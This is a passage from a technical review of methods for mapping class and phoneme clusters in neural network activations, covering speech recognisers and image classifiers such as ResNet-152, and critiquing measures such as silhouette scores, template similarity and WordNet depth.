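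The analyst has to cut the tree into clusters before computing the score, and the height of the cut can change the result. In the linkage example, complete linkage joins the four classes A = 0, B = 2, C = 4.5 and D = 7.2 at heights of 2, 2.7 and 7.2. Cutting this tree at a height of 3 gives {A, B} and {C, D}, with a score of 0.48. Cutting it at 2.5 gives {A, B}, {C} and {D}, with a score of 0.19.

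Krug cut each tree at four distances, at the 87th, 90th, 93rd and 96th percentiles. Higher cut-offs produce fewer, larger clusters. Krug chose this range by trial because it led to different numbers of clusters in these networks.

### How the cut-off changes the ranking

The layer 5 scores, averaged over the four cut-offs, match Krug's expectation. The letter model scored 0.09, the frozen model 0.15 and the fine-tuned model 0.16. All three scores are low, however, and the largest difference between any two models was in the output layer, where the letter model scored higher than the frozen one.

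The individual cut-offs lead to different conclusions:

| Phoneme clusters | Letter model | Pre-trained models |
|---|---|---|
| 87th and 90th percentiles | Higher scores | Lower scores |
| 93rd and 96th percentiles | Score falls from layer 4 to layer 5 | Score rises strongly from layer 4 to layer 5 |
| Average, layer 5 | 0.09 | 0.15 (frozen), 0.16 (fine-tuned) |
| Average, output layer | 0.31 | 0.21 (frozen) |

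An analyst using only the 87th percentile would have concluded that the letter model clustered phonemes better. Averaging does not resolve this conflict, because the average depends on which cut-offs are included. Adding two lower cut-offs could have reduced or reversed the difference in layer 5. *Analyzing and Visualizing Deep Neural Networks for Speech Recognition* acknowledges that the result is sensitive to this choice and recommends testing several settings.

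The paper attributes the letter model's drop at layer 5 to coincidence, since nothing about that layer is special in a network without pre-training. That is reasonable, but if a marked change between two layers can happen by chance in one model, the rise in the pre-trained models might also be chance. The agreement between the frozen and fine-tuned models is only weak evidence against chance, because one started as a copy of the other. Training several networks from different random starting weights, as Sejnowski and Rosenberg did with NETtalk, would show how much the scores vary.

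### The phoneme maps in layers 4 and 5

Krug used the 96th percentile to look more closely at layers 4 and 5, where the scores changed most. In layer 5 of the letter model, one cluster contained most of the vowels. NETtalk had separated vowels from consonants too, but it learned from the correct phonemes, while this network received only letters.

Cutting the same tree at the 87th percentile splits the vowels into three groups. Krug found that each group contained mostly high, mid or low vowels, which differ in the height of the tongue. Other clusters contained nasal sounds ("n" and "ng"), hissing sounds ("s", "z", "sh" and the middle sound of "measure") and plosives, which release a burst of air ("k", "p", "b" and "g").

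These groups only partly match their names. The plosives "t" and "d" are in other clusters, and "m" is separate from the other nasals. The closure before a "g" lies between two nasals in the row order, so it must belong to the nasal cluster.

Evidence from another network suggests that averaging does not create such groups. *Inferring phonemic classes from CNN activation maps using clustering techniques*, by Pellegrini and Mouysset, examines a convolutional network that recognises the sounds of French. They clustered 100 individual examples of each sound instead of class averages. One of their methods found seven clusters, including one with 92% of the nasal consonants, one with 81% of the fricatives (hissing and similar sounds) and one with 68% of the plosives. With 33 clusters, one for each French sound, the clusters matched individual sounds better in deeper layers. This network was trained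 to predict sounds directly, so the results do not show that training on letters also produces these groups.

The letter model's phoneme clusters changed considerably between adjacent layers. Layers 4 and 5 had the same number of clusters, but 35.4% of all phoneme pairs shared a cluster in only one of the two layers.

This figure is hard to interpret without a baseline. Sixty phonemes form 1,770 pairs. If both layers divided the phonemes into four clusters of 15, and the two divisions were unrelated, about 36% of the pairs would change. The real clusters differ in size, so the chance level could be higher or lower, and Krug does not report it. The alignment may also affect the figure, because Krug's method chooses the most sensitive time separately for each layer, so it can centre the same recording on different moments. Correlating the 1,770 distances in layer 4 with those in layer 5 would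 at least avoid the effect of the cut-off.

### Does one large cluster mean good phoneme coding?

By contrast, at the 96th percentile, the frozen model's layer 4 had two main clusters (those with at least three phonemes), and layer 5 had only one. Krug considers this a sign that layer 5 represents individual phonemes well, in which case the network spreads the phonemes evenly and can distinguish each from all the others. Krug interprets the letter model's separate clusters as higher-level concepts, such as groups of similar sounds.

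Part of this reading has independent support. The frozen model's layer 5 came from a network whose output layer predicted phonemes from it, so that layer must contain a good deal of information about them. A network that separates every phoneme does not need to group them. But we know layer 5 contains phoneme information from how Krug built the model, and a single case cannot establish that one large cluster generally means good phoneme coding.

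The silhouette score does not support an even spread of phonemes. If all phonemes were equally far apart, a_i would equal b_i for every phoneme that shared a cluster, and the score would be 0 however the analyst divided them. The score also requires at least two clusters, so the single main cluster in layer 5 must have had at least one small cluster beside it, which Krug's definition leaves out.

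A few outlying classes can produce a high score. Suppose ten classes are all at a distance of 1 from each other, and an eleventh is at a distance of 2 from all of them. Cutting the tree between these values leaves a cluster of ten and a single class. Each of the ten scores (2 − 1) / 2 = 0.5, and the mean score is 0.45. This score reflects how unusual the eleventh class is and doesn't measure how well the network distinguishes the other ten.

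Krug recognises this problem in another map from the same study. In layer 5 of the letter model, "j" stood apart from one large cluster of all the other letters. The score was high, but Krug suspects an artefact because "j" was the rarest letter, with only 160 predictions. Krug notes that the map resembles the frozen model's phoneme map, but with much larger distances between the letters. That difference does not explain why one large cluster should be an artefact for letters but a sign of good coding for phonemes.

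The distances between phonemes were also much smaller in the frozen model than in the letter model. The phonemes may still be easy to distinguish, because that also depends on how much the individual examples vary, which a map of class averages does not show. If two averages are 1 apart, the phonemes are easy to separate when the examples of each stay within 0.1 of their average, and hard to separate when they scatter by 5.

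Krug interprets both outcomes favourably, taking one cluster to mean good phoneme coding and several to mean useful concepts. A linear classifier, like those Alsallakh and colleagues trained on AlexNet's layers, could test this interpretation. If the classifier identified phonemes as accurately from layer 5 of the letter model as from layer 5 of the frozen model, the number of clusters would be a poor measure of phoneme coding. Krug's interpretation would also be weaker if an untrained network produced one large cluster, or if the frozen model's high score disappeared when the rarest phonemes were removed.

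### Letters compared with phonemes

In the last comparison, Krug tested whether the letter model represents phonemes as a step on the way to letters. Krug grouped the same activations once by the letter the network predicted and once by the phoneme annotated at the centre of each stretch. *Analyzing and Visualizing Deep Neural Networks for Speech Recognition* does not make clear whether this labelling came before or after the alignment. If it came before, the alignment could have moved some examples to a sound that didn't match their label.

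Letters scored higher than phonemes in every layer except the last two. In layer 5, however, the letters' high score came mainly from the isolated "j", while the phonemes formed groups of related sounds despite their lower score. Krug also found it odd that "r" was closest to "a", "o" and "u" in this layer. One possible after-the-fact explanation is that many American speakers blend the "r" into the vowel in "car", "for" and "fur", but the map alone cannot confirm this.

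In the output layer, the letters now formed one cluster with all the vowel letters and another with letters for hissing sounds. The phoneme clusters no longer matched any type of sound, although pauses were clearly separate. This fits a network that represents sounds in the middle layers and spelling at the end.

Krug was surprised that letters did not score better than phonemes in the output layer of a network trained to predict letters. However, a network does not need to group letters to distinguish them well. In Krug's earlier work, which used the network's final probabilities, the letters in the output layer were almost equally far apart. Equal distances are useless for clustering, so the later maps use the values from before the conversion to probabilities.

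Averaging also affects letters more than phonemes, because a letter's profile can mostly reflect its most frequent sound. For example, the average input for the letter "a" resembled the vowel in "cat" more than the one in "father", probably because the "cat" vowel was more common in the recordings. Krug therefore mapped individual phonemes instead of averaging over broad groups such as vowels.

Results for LibriSpeech, a much larger collection of recordings based on audiobooks, differ from those for TIMIT. Krug and Stober tested an 11-layer letter network trained on LibriSpeech, using five cut-offs from the 75th to the 95th percentile. In its deeper layers, phonemes scored higher than letters at every cut-off. Layer 9 had the highest phoneme score, but its clusters were large and did not separate types of sound. Recognisable groups appeared only from layer 10 on, where the score was lower.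 Krug had already placed the first clusters of similar phonemes in layer 9 and more distinct ones in layer 10 in *Introspection* (2019), a set of lecture slides on the earlier, time-independent profiles.

The two studies differ in too many ways to tell why their results disagree. LibriSpeech has no phoneme annotations, so Krug and Stober used another network to estimate the phonemes from the spelling. They also computed the phoneme score for the input spectrograms as a baseline. The score fell from the input to layer 5, so the early layers made the phoneme clusters less distinct than they were in the spectrograms.

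## Places365, Mini-ImageNet and CIFAR-100: class groups compared with errors, weights and word meanings

Krug judged the phoneme clusters by whether they matched known types of speech sound. Several studies of image classifiers check class groups more systematically by comparing them with the network's errors and with the distances between words in WordNet. Most of these studies compare classes by prediction scores or last-layer weights rather than averaged activations, so their results apply to cluster maps only as far as these measures correspond to class profiles.

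### Comparing scenes by their prediction scores

In *Visualizing Classification Structure of Large-Scale Classifiers*, Alsallakh, Yan and colleagues (2020) wanted a replacement for the confusion matrix, which is mostly empty when there are many classes. Their main example is Places365, a set of photographs of 365 kinds of scene. Its confusion matrix has 133,225 cells, but there are only 36,500 validation images, so at least about 73% of the cells must be zero.

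Their measure uses the classifier's scores for all classes, not just its first guess. The similarity of two classes is the Pearson correlation of their scores over all images, so it is high if images that score high for one class tend to score high for the other. A correctly classified image of a bedroom therefore counts towards the similarity of "bedroom" and "hotel room" if "hotel room" scored almost as high. The measure needs no labels and works when an image belongs to several classes.

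Although the measure does not use hidden activations directly, it depends on them. The raw score of class j, called a logit, is w_j · a(x) + b_j, where a(x) is the activation vector of the last hidden layer, w_j is the vector of weights leading to the class's output neuron, and b_j is a constant. The correlation between the logits of classes j and k is therefore

ρ_jk = w_jᵀ S w_k / √( w_jᵀ S w_j · w_kᵀ S w_k ),

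where S is the covariance matrix of the activations, which records how strongly each pair of neurons varies together across the images. If all neurons varied independently and by the same amount, S would cancel out, and the similarity would be the cosine between the two weight vectors.

### Why probabilities hide the broad groups

Classifiers usually convert their logits into probabilities that add up to 1. The conversion is exponential, so it enlarges the lead of the top class and squeezes the others towards zero. For a photograph of a bedroom, a classifier with four classes might produce these scores:

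| Class | Logit | Probability | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedroom | 10 | 95.0% | 1 |
| Hotel room | 7 | 4.7% | 2 |
| Living room | 4 | 0.24% | 3 |
| Beach | 0 | 0.004% | 4 |

The logit for living room is much higher than the logit for beach. But both probabilities are almost zero, so the image contributes very little to the similarity of bedrooms and living rooms when probabilities are used.

Alsallakh and colleagues found this effect with an AlexNet trained on Places365. When they correlated probabilities, most pairs of classes had similarities in a narrow range, and a few had much higher ones. A heat map of such values uses most of its colours on those few pairs, so it still shows small, tight clusters but not the broad groups.

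Correlating the logits made the distribution less skewed. Replacing the probabilities with their ranks made it nearly normal but discarded the fine differences between scores. The researchers recommend trying both. Skew can also be a problem in a map of class profiles, because a few very distant classes can take up most of the colour scale.

### What the reordered matrices show

The researchers ordered the logit-based matrix by hierarchical clustering with complete linkage. Two large blocks appeared on the diagonal, one for rooms and one for outdoor scenes. The Places365 curators' two-level taxonomy also begins with indoor and outdoor scenes, and it divides the outdoor ones into natural and man-made. When the researchers ordered the matrix by this taxonomy, they again saw dense blocks, which largely matched the smaller blocks from the clustering.

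The clustering did not use the taxonomy, so this is agreement with an independent standard. But it doesn't show that the network had learned what a room is, because indoor and outdoor photographs also differ in light, sky and vegetation. The paper's accompanying code uses ResNet-18 instead of AlexNet, according to Ecosyste.ms' *blocks*, a catalogue page for the project, so the matrix it produces may look different.

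In other data sets, the matrix differed from the official grouping. AudioSet contains about two million sound clips with 527 labels. Its taxonomy puts the labels for indoor and outdoor settings in a minor category called "acoustic environment", but in the matrix they formed two of the four major groups, alongside music and animals. Where a sound was recorded apparently influenced the scores strongly.

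A tree can separate similar classes because each class can be in only one branch. This happened with VGGFace, a collection of photographs of 2,622 celebrities. The clustering divided the celebrities into men and women, and both groups included actors who appeared mostly in black-and-white photographs. The cells for these two subgroups showed that they were similar, but they were far apart in the tree. Celebrities who usually wear glasses were also similar to one another, but the tree scattered them over many branches. The researchers recovered this group with fuzzy clustering, which lets a class belong to several groups.

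They then collected new photographs of the same people without glasses. The classifier's scores for the correct person dropped significantly, and it often misidentified people. This tested directly whether the classifier relied on glasses, as the matrix had suggested.

### Class templates

Filus, Romaszewski and Żarski (2025), in *Semantic Depth Matters*, compared classes without running any images through the network. They measured the cosine similarity between the classes' weight vectors w_j, which they call templates. For activation vectors of a given magnitude, a class's logit is highest when the vector points in the same direction as the class's template. The template is therefore a kind of ideal response for the class, so it seems natural to use it in place of the class profile.

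The substitution is limited because a template exists only for the last hidden layer and only for the classes in the output. Krug could not have used templates to map phonemes inside a letter recogniser, because that network has no output neurons for phonemes.

Even in the last hidden layer, a class's profile differs from its template, because the profile contains everything the class's examples have in common, while the template mainly contains what separates the class from the others. In the earlier example of two classes with the profiles (9, 1, 2) and (9, 2, 1), the first neuron doesn't help tell them apart, so a classifier could use the templates (0, −1, 1) and (0, 1, −1). These templates point in opposite directions, as do the centred profiles but not the plain ones.

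A template can also differ from a centred profile if some neurons vary a lot within each class, because a good classifier gives those neurons less weight. Templates are therefore a good substitute for centred profiles only when the examples of each class scatter by about the same amount in every direction.

Cosine similarity between templates has another problem. Adding the same vector to every template adds the same amount to every logit, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. But it does change the angles:

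| Templates of A, B and C | A and B | A and C | B and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, −1) | 0 | −0.71 | −0.71 |
| (1, −3), (0, −2), (−1, −4) | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

The second row comes from subtracting 3 from the second entry of each template. Both sets give identical predictions for every input, but the closest pair is A and B in the first set and B and C in the second. Weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, tends to shrink this shared component, and centring the templates removes it completely.

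### Similarity graphs and Similarity Depth

Filus and colleagues trained eight image networks on Mini-ImageNet, which has 50,000 training and 10,000 test images in 100 ImageNet classes. They also ran experiments on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of very small images. Some of the networks are convolutional, and others are vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and compute how the patches relate to one another.

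For each network, the researchers turned the table of template similarities into a graph, with classes as points and similarities as lines, called edges. A hundred classes have 4,950 possible edges. To keep only the important ones, they divided the classes into clusters and computed a maximum spanning tree for each cluster, which connects all its classes through the strongest edges without forming a loop. Without the clustering step, a single tree connects all 100 classes with 99 edges. Single linkage would use the same edges to merge the classes, so the graph, like that method, tends to connect classes in long chains. In the ConvNeXt network, for example, one chain ran from hunting dog through lion, arctic fox and white wolf to malamute.

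Similarity Depth measures how specific these connections are according to WordNet. For two classes, let d(c₁, c₂) be the depth of their most specific shared ancestor, counted from "entity" at level 1. The Similarity Depth of a graph with the edges E is the mean over its edges:

SD = (1 / |E|) · Σ d(c₁, c₂), with the sum running over all edges (c₁, c₂) in E.

A golden retriever and a garbage truck are both a "whole" (level 4), while a golden retriever and a coral reef share only "object" (level 3). The researchers also built graphs from WordNet similarities to find out how deep a graph based on meaning would be.

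They also tested DINOv2, a network trained without labels, and CLIP, which learned from images paired with text. Neither has templates for these classes, so the researchers compared aggregated image features instead, which are closer to class profiles. The table gives the result without clustering and the range over all five settings, four of which used a clustering method:

| Source of the similarities | Without clustering | Range |
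|---|---|---|
| WordNet, by path length | 8.52 | 8.39–8.96 |
| CLIP | 7.82 | 7.58–7.87 |
| DINOv2 | 7.68 | 7.55–7.75 |
| ViT-B | 7.64 | 7.41–7.70 |
| EfficientNetV2 | 7.62 | 7.34–7.68 |
| Swin | 7.58 | 7.39–7.66 |
| MobileNetV2 | 7.34 | 7.32–7.47 |
| ConvNeXt | 7.33 | 7.29–7.51 |
| ResNet-152 | 7.29 | 7.20–7.57 |
| DenseNet-121 | 7.13 | 6.66–7.36 |
| MaxViT | 7.08 | 6.68–7.43 |

All the networks came within about two levels of WordNet's graphs. Levels 7 to 9 contain concepts such as "chordate" and "wheeled vehicle", so Filus and colleagues conclude that the networks encode specific categories.

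An average of 7.5 could come from a graph in which half the links join carnivores at level 12 and the other half join unrelated objects at level 3. WordNet is also much deeper for some classes than for others, with 18 levels on the path to "golden retriever" and eight on the path to "coral reef". A network with many links between dogs therefore gets a high score even if its other links make little sense. The paper doesn't give the score for a graph with random links, which would show how much of the score comes from WordNet's shape.

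The ranking of the networks is also uncertain. For DenseNet-121, changing the clustering method changed the result by 0.70, more than the 0.56 difference between the highest and lowest of the eight trained networks without clustering. The researchers favour affinity propagation partly because it raises the depth, but it lowered the depth for four of the eight networks.

### Do similar templates lead to errors?

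To compare the templates with the errors, Filus and colleagues built a second graph for each network from its confusion matrix. They converted each row into proportions and averaged the two directions of each confusion, such as cats classified as dogs and dogs classified as cats. Similarity Graph Compliance is the share of edges in a source graph s that a target graph t also contains. It has a strict and an extended form:

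SGC_strict = |E_s ∩ E_t| / |E_s|

SGC_extended = (number of edges in E_s whose two classes are connected by any path in t) / |E_s|

Suppose the template graph has the edges cat–lion, lion–fox and car–truck, and the confusion graph has only cat–lion and cat–fox. With the template graph as the source, strict compliance is 0.33 because one of its three edges is also in the confusion graph. Extended compliance is 0.67 because lion and fox are also connected in the confusion graph, through cat. These values measure the share of similarities that lead to confusions. With the confusion graph as the source, strict compliance is 0.5 and extended compliance is 1, which measure the share of confusions that the similarities can explain.

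The extended form is informative only if the target graph has several separate parts. In a single spanning tree, a path connects every pair of classes, so the score is 1 for any network.

The researchers found that compliance rose with Similarity Depth, most clearly for the share of similarities that lead to confusions. They take this to mean that a network with a deeper hierarchy makes more predictable errors. The relationship may have a simpler explanation, because both measures use the same template graph. If a network's templates are noisy, some of the graph's edges will be arbitrary, which would lower both the depth and the compliance. Eight networks with similar depths are too few to distinguish between these explanations.

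### How the similarities develop during training

In *Inspecting Training Dynamics of Similarity Development in Supervised Vision Networks* (2025), Filus and Żarski followed the templates of six networks over 400 epochs on Mini-ImageNet. They describe three phases. First, the most similar classes quickly move closer together and the least similar ones move apart. The similarity of the closest classes peaked after about 15 epochs in convolutional networks and about 40 in transformers. The networks then separate the similar classes again, and finally the similarities stabilize.

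The match with WordNet improved most in about the first 25 epochs, while accuracy kept rising substantially for 50 to 100 epochs. After five epochs, ResNet-18's template map already had separate blocks for animals and artefacts, much as AlexNet's confusion matrix had after one epoch in the Blocks study. The blocks took longer to appear in ResNet-18's errors than in its templates.

The match with WordNet declined slightly after its peak. Filus and Żarski suggest two reasons. The networks may learn relations that WordNet's hierarchy doesn't capture, such as that between an animal and its habitat, or they may push similar classes apart to avoid confusing them. The second explanation fits the falling similarity of the closest classes, but both could be true.

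The researchers scaled each table of similarities to values from 0 to 1 and measured the match as the cosine between the two tables. Like cosine distance between uncentred profiles, this measure can make unrelated data look similar. Two unrelated tables of random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1 would have a cosine of about 0.75. The cosine can also change with the spread of the similarities, even if their order stays the same. Other distance measures gave similar overall trends, though a rank correlation would have avoided these problems.

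Their other measure does use ranks. For each error, it ranks the classes by similarity to the true class and finds how far down the list the predicted class is. A score of 1 would mean that every wrong guess was at the top of the list, and random guesses would average about 0.5. By the end of training, errors scored about 0.75 when the classes were ranked by WordNet similarity. This is above chance, so the errors were related to meaning, but the average wrong guess was still about a quarter of the way down the list.

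### Agreement between different networks

If class groups reflect something about the images, different networks should produce similar ones. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, combined the templates of ten ImageNet classifiers, five transformers and five convolutional networks, into one consensus distance. For each classifier m, they computed the cosine distance D_ij^(m) between the templates of classes i and j. They then standardised the distances, so that a classifier with widely spread values would not dominate, and averaged them:

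D_ij = (1 / 10) · Σ (D_ij^(m) − μ_m) / σ_m, with the sum running over the ten classifiers,

where μ_m and σ_m are the mean and standard deviation of classifier m's distances. Finally, they rescaled the result to run from 0 to 1.

The researchers examined the 15 nearest neighbours of three classes in the consensus and in three of the individual classifiers. Each time, "hen" was among birds, "holster" among weapons and "coral reef" among sea creatures, although the exact order of the neighbours varied. An analyst can therefore trust a map's broad groups more than its smallest branches, as with Sejnowski and Rosenberg's three NETtalk trees. But this evidence covers only a few classes, and all ten classifiers learned from the same ImageNet labels.

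The agreement was weaker for three transformers trained without labels. Bersch and colleagues fitted a new output layer to each, using ImageNet's labels. The rank correlations between the resulting template distances and the consensus were 0.25, 0.24 and 0.56.

To test whether the distances predict behaviour, the researchers cut objects out of photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds from other classes, producing 953,862 images. Across 35 networks, accuracy averaged 14.5 percentage points lower on backgrounds from the most distant classes than on those from the closest. With the new template distances from the three other transformers, the drop was 8 to 12 points, even though those distances agreed only moderately with the consensus.

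For DINOv2, one of the three transformers, the researchers also measured the distance between two classes' image features, using each image's closest matches in the other class. This distance correlated better with the consensus than the DINOv2 templates did (0.43 against 0.24). Yet accuracy first fell with this distance and then rose to slightly above its starting value. The test compared individual images rather than class profiles, but it shows that templates and activations from the same network can lead to different conclusions.

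### Trees built from templates

In *NBDT*, Wan, Dunlap and colleagues (2020) replaced the network's last layer with a neural-backed decision tree built from the templates. They scaled all templates to length 1 and clustered them hierarchically. Each class is a leaf, and each join's weight vector is the average of the templates below it. At each join, the classifier multiplies the image's activations by the vectors of the two branches and converts the results into probabilities. The probability of a class is the product of the probabilities along the path to its leaf.

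Using the whole path lets the classifier recover from an uncertain decision near the top. Suppose an image has a 55% probability of being an animal and 45% of being a vehicle. If cat and dog each get half of the animal branch, each has a 27.5% probability. If truck gets 90% of the vehicle branch, it has a 40.5% probability, so the classifier chooses truck even though the first decision favoured animals.

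Wan and colleagues preferred templates to WordNet because they expected visual similarity to matter more than meaning. In WordNet, a bird is closer to a cat than to a plane, but photographs of birds and planes often both have sky in the background. After further training with a loss based on the tree, the template trees were more accurate than the WordNet trees on all three data sets in the comparison.

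Yao, Chen and Kuo (2026), in *HCL-FF*, reused the template tree for a different purpose. They train each layer separately, without sending errors back through the network, and use the tree to give early layers broad groups to learn and later layers narrower ones. In their experiment, WordNet did slightly better:

| Study and data set | Without a tree | Template tree | WordNet tree |
|---|---|---|---|
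| Wan and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 94.97% | 94.82% | 94.37% |
| Wan and colleagues, CIFAR-100 | 75.92% | 77.09% | 74.08% |
| Wan and colleagues, TinyImageNet | 64.13% | 64.23% | 60.26% |
| Yao and colleagues, CIFAR-100 | 63.77% | 70.76% | 71.01% |

The 0.25-point difference between the two trees in the last row is too small to matter. Elsewhere in the paper, Yao and colleagues report a mean of 70.09% over five runs for the template version, so their figures for the same method differ by more than 0.25 points.

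The two studies may be compatible. The decision tree reuses the averaged templates to classify images, and an average represents its members well only if they are similar. A tree built from the templates therefore has an advantage in this task, regardless of what its groups mean. It loses this advantage when it only supplies training targets.

Both studies appear to use Ward's method. *HCL-FF* names it, and *Computing Class Hierarchies from Classifiers* (2021) reports that Wan and colleagues used it. Yao and colleagues describe computing cosine distances first, although Ward's method requires Euclidean distances. An analyst can avoid this conflict by applying Ward's method to the scaled templates instead. *Computing Class Hierarchies from Classifiers* builds its own hierarchy from the confusion matrix. A class in this hierarchy can have more than one parent, which could accommodate cases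 like the celebrities with glasses.

### Meaning, appearance or background?

A match with WordNet is hard to interpret because things with related meanings often look alike and appear in the same places. Two kinds of fish, for example, are close in WordNet, have similar shapes and are usually photographed in water, and any of these could be why a network groups them. Classes that look alike but have unrelated meanings, or the reverse, are more informative.

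Filus and colleagues found several such pairs among the strongest template similarities:

| Pair | Network | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| Coral reef and rock beauty (a reef fish) | EfficientNetV2 | They appear in the same photographs |
| Coral reef and bolete (a mushroom) | EfficientNetV2 | Both grow in clumps of similar shape |
| Toucan and green mamba (a snake) | MaxViT | Green markings and similar surroundings |
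| Robin and stage | MaxViT | Plain backgrounds, and instruments that resemble branches |

To find these reasons, the researchers looked for the images of each class that were most and least similar to the other class's template. For the reef and the fish, the least similar images were a reef photographed from a distance and a fish out of water. These images support the idea of a shared setting, but the researchers did not test this by removing the water from a photograph and measuring the change. The explanation for the robin and the stage is more speculative.

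The template trees contain similar groups. Wan and colleagues tried to name each join after the most specific WordNet concept that covers its classes. However, some joins group fish with boats, which share only a watery setting, or pencils with wires, which are both cylindrical. WordNet has no suitable name for these joins, so the automatic label is a very general word that doesn't show the visual reason for the group.

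Bersch and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on backgrounds. They removed the main object from 1,137 ImageNet photographs and filled the gap by artificially extending the scene. Six representative networks still identified the missing object an average of 13.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. Across all 35 networks, about 25% of wrong guesses were among the 25 classes closest to the correct one in the consensus distance. Shuffling the labels reduced this to 2.9%.

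A classifier can therefore often pick the right group of similar classes from the background alone. The object still matters more, since accuracy fell by only about 12 to 16 points when the researchers placed the cut-out object on a plain or random background. But classes may appear close together on a cluster map partly because their images have similar backgrounds, so a map that puts fish beside other sea creatures is weak evidence that the network has learned what a fish is.

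The same study shows that WordNet distance and template distance are not interchangeable. In the experiment with pasted objects, accuracy fell steadily as the template distance between object and background grew. For the same images, accuracy fell at first and then rose again as WordNet distance grew.

An analyst could also use the cut-out objects to test directly whether a cluster map depends on the background. This would involve computing one set of class profiles from the original photographs and another from the objects on a neutral background, then comparing the distances between classes. Groups that appear only with the original photographs would depend on the background. Groups that appear in both maps could still reflect shape or colour, so the test would not show whether the classifier groups objects by appearance or by meaning.

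## ResNet-152 and ChannelExplorer: what averaging hides

A class profile reduces all the images of a class to a single point, which is a fair summary only if the images lie around that point. Suppose half the photographs of apples show whole fruit and produce the activations (0, 4) in two neurons, while the other half show cut fruit and produce (4, 0). The profile is (2, 2), which resembles neither kind of photograph. If every photograph of a keyboard produces (2, 1) and every photograph of a tomato produces (0, 5), the Euclidean distances are:

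| Pair | Between the profiles | Between the closest images |
|---|---|---|
| Apples and keyboards | 1 | 2.24 |
| Apples and tomatoes | 3.61 | 1 |

A cluster map would join apples with keyboards, although half the apples are much closer to the tomatoes. Aligning the inputs helped with speech but would not solve this problem, because whole and cut apples activate different neurons wherever they appear in the image.

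For two classes with the profiles p and q, the mean squared distance between an image of one and an image of the other is

‖p − q‖² + V_p + V_q,

where V is the mean squared distance of a class's images from their own profile. A cluster map uses only the first term. For apples and keyboards, the three terms are 1, 8 and 0. The 8 is a warning that apples vary a lot, but a single wide cloud of images could have the same V as two tight groups. To tell these apart, an analyst has to compare individual images.

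### Types of mushroom

Alsallakh and colleagues built such a comparison into Blocks, alongside its response map of class averages. For a selected class and layer, the program correlates the layer's responses to every pair of images in the class. It then orders the images by spectral clustering, which finds groups from the main patterns in the table of correlations. For the class "mushroom", several blocks appear on the table's diagonal, each containing a different type, such as red mushrooms. A second map shows which neurons respond to which images, and selecting a block reorders the neurons by their responses to its images.

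The network can give all these images the same label because its last layers are fully connected, which lets the output neuron for "mushroom" combine many different features. The types can therefore be far apart in an intermediate layer without causing errors, so a confusion matrix would not reveal them either. Repeating the analysis in successive layers shows where the types begin to separate.

The mushroom example shows that a class can contain hidden subclasses, but not how common such subclasses are. Alsallakh and colleagues give no numerical test for when a block is distinct enough to count as a subclass.

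### Finding groups without labels

In Blocks, the user still starts from a labelled class. In *Hierarchical nucleation in deep neural networks*, Doimo, Ansuini and colleagues (2020) instead searched for groups among images of many classes at once, without using the labels. They analyzed ResNet-152, a 152-layer ImageNet classifier, using 300 training images from each of 300 randomly chosen classes. Doimo's doctoral thesis, *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025), repeats this analysis and extends it to other networks.

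The method treats each image as a point in the space of a layer's activations and looks for places where the points are crowded:

1. For each image, it measures the distance r to the 30th nearest neighbour. The density around the image is ρ = k / (N · ω · r^d), where k is 30, N is the number of images, d is the number of directions in which the images actually vary, and ω is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions.
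2. An image is a peak if it has a higher density than all 30 of its neighbours and is not among the neighbours of any denser image.
3. Every other image joins the same peak as its nearest neighbour of higher density.
4. The densest point on the border between two peaks is their saddle, like the pass between two mountains. If a peak barely rises above the saddle, the method merges it with the other peak.

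The value of d is typically between 10 and 100, even in layers with about 100,000 neurons. Under the thesis's formula and settings, a peak must be about 5.4 times as dense as the saddle to remain separate. Peaks with densities of 100 and 80 would merge if the saddle's density were 60, but not if it were 10.

Doimo and colleagues used the labels only afterwards, to check which classes each peak contained. A class with two distinct kinds of image could therefore have two peaks, and two classes with similar activations in that layer could share one. But the network was trained with labels, and the researchers analyzed images from its training set, so the peaks might be less distinct for new photographs.

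### From one peak to hundreds

The peaks changed greatly from layer to layer:

| Layer | Main peaks | Share of an image's 30 nearest neighbours that belong to its class |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (input) | Two, roughly light and dark images | Close to 0 |
| 34 | One | Close to 0 |
| 97 | Two, mostly animals and mostly artefacts | Close to 0 |
| 142 | The same two, with 97% of the images | 10% |
| 145 | Small groups, such as three breeds of dog or three kinds of car | 20% |
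| 148 | Groups such as insects, birds, ships and buildings, and some single classes | 50% |
| 153 (output) | Mostly one class each | 83% |

The early layers removed the distinction between light and dark images, which doesn't help with classification. The network then separated broad groups before narrow ones, and most of the single classes emerged within about ten layers near the end. The fine groups came from training, since in an untrained ResNet-152 more than 85% of the images were in peaks of over 1,000 images at every layer the thesis examines.

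The split between animals and artefacts was very imperfect. Doimo and colleagues measured it with the adjusted Rand index, which measures how often two groupings agree on whether a pair of images belongs together, corrected for chance. It is 0 for random groupings and 1 for identical ones. For animals and artefacts, it reached only 0.22 by layer 142. If the two peaks had been equal in size and had contained every image, a score of 0.22 would mean that about 73% of the images were in the correct peak.

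The network also learned the broad groups first. After one epoch, 90% of an image's nearest neighbours at the output were from the same broad group, animals or objects, while the match with the 300 classes improved gradually over all 90 epochs. This agrees with what Alsallakh and colleagues saw in AlexNet's confusion matrices.

Earlier layers contain information about the classes, even though the classes appear late and suddenly. Doimo trained linear classifiers on the layers and found that their accuracy on the 300 classes rose almost steadily through the network. For animals and objects, it stopped improving around layer 124. The peak method needs a gap between groups of images to separate them, but a linear classifier can use labels to draw a boundary where there is no gap.

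A class-level cluster map can also show differences between classes whose individual images are not separated. Averaging activations over 300 images cancels much of the scatter, so the profiles of two dog breeds could differ reliably in layer 97 even though the images of both breeds are in the same large peak. The map could then show a neat tree of breeds for that layer.

This is less of a concern for simple data. In MNIST, 78% of an image's nearest neighbours by raw pixels belong to the same class as the image, and nearly all do from layer 34 onward in a ResNet-152 trained on the digits. When Doimo shrank the digits and moved them to random positions, the raw-pixel figure fell to about 17%.

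Comparing individual images can also mislead. In layer 34, a few very simple images, such as dots or blobs on plain backgrounds, were among the nearest neighbours of a large share of the others, so an analyst who looked only at nearest neighbours might conclude that most photographs resemble them. One of these simple images was a neighbour of 75,663 of the 90,000 images.

### The tree of animals at the output

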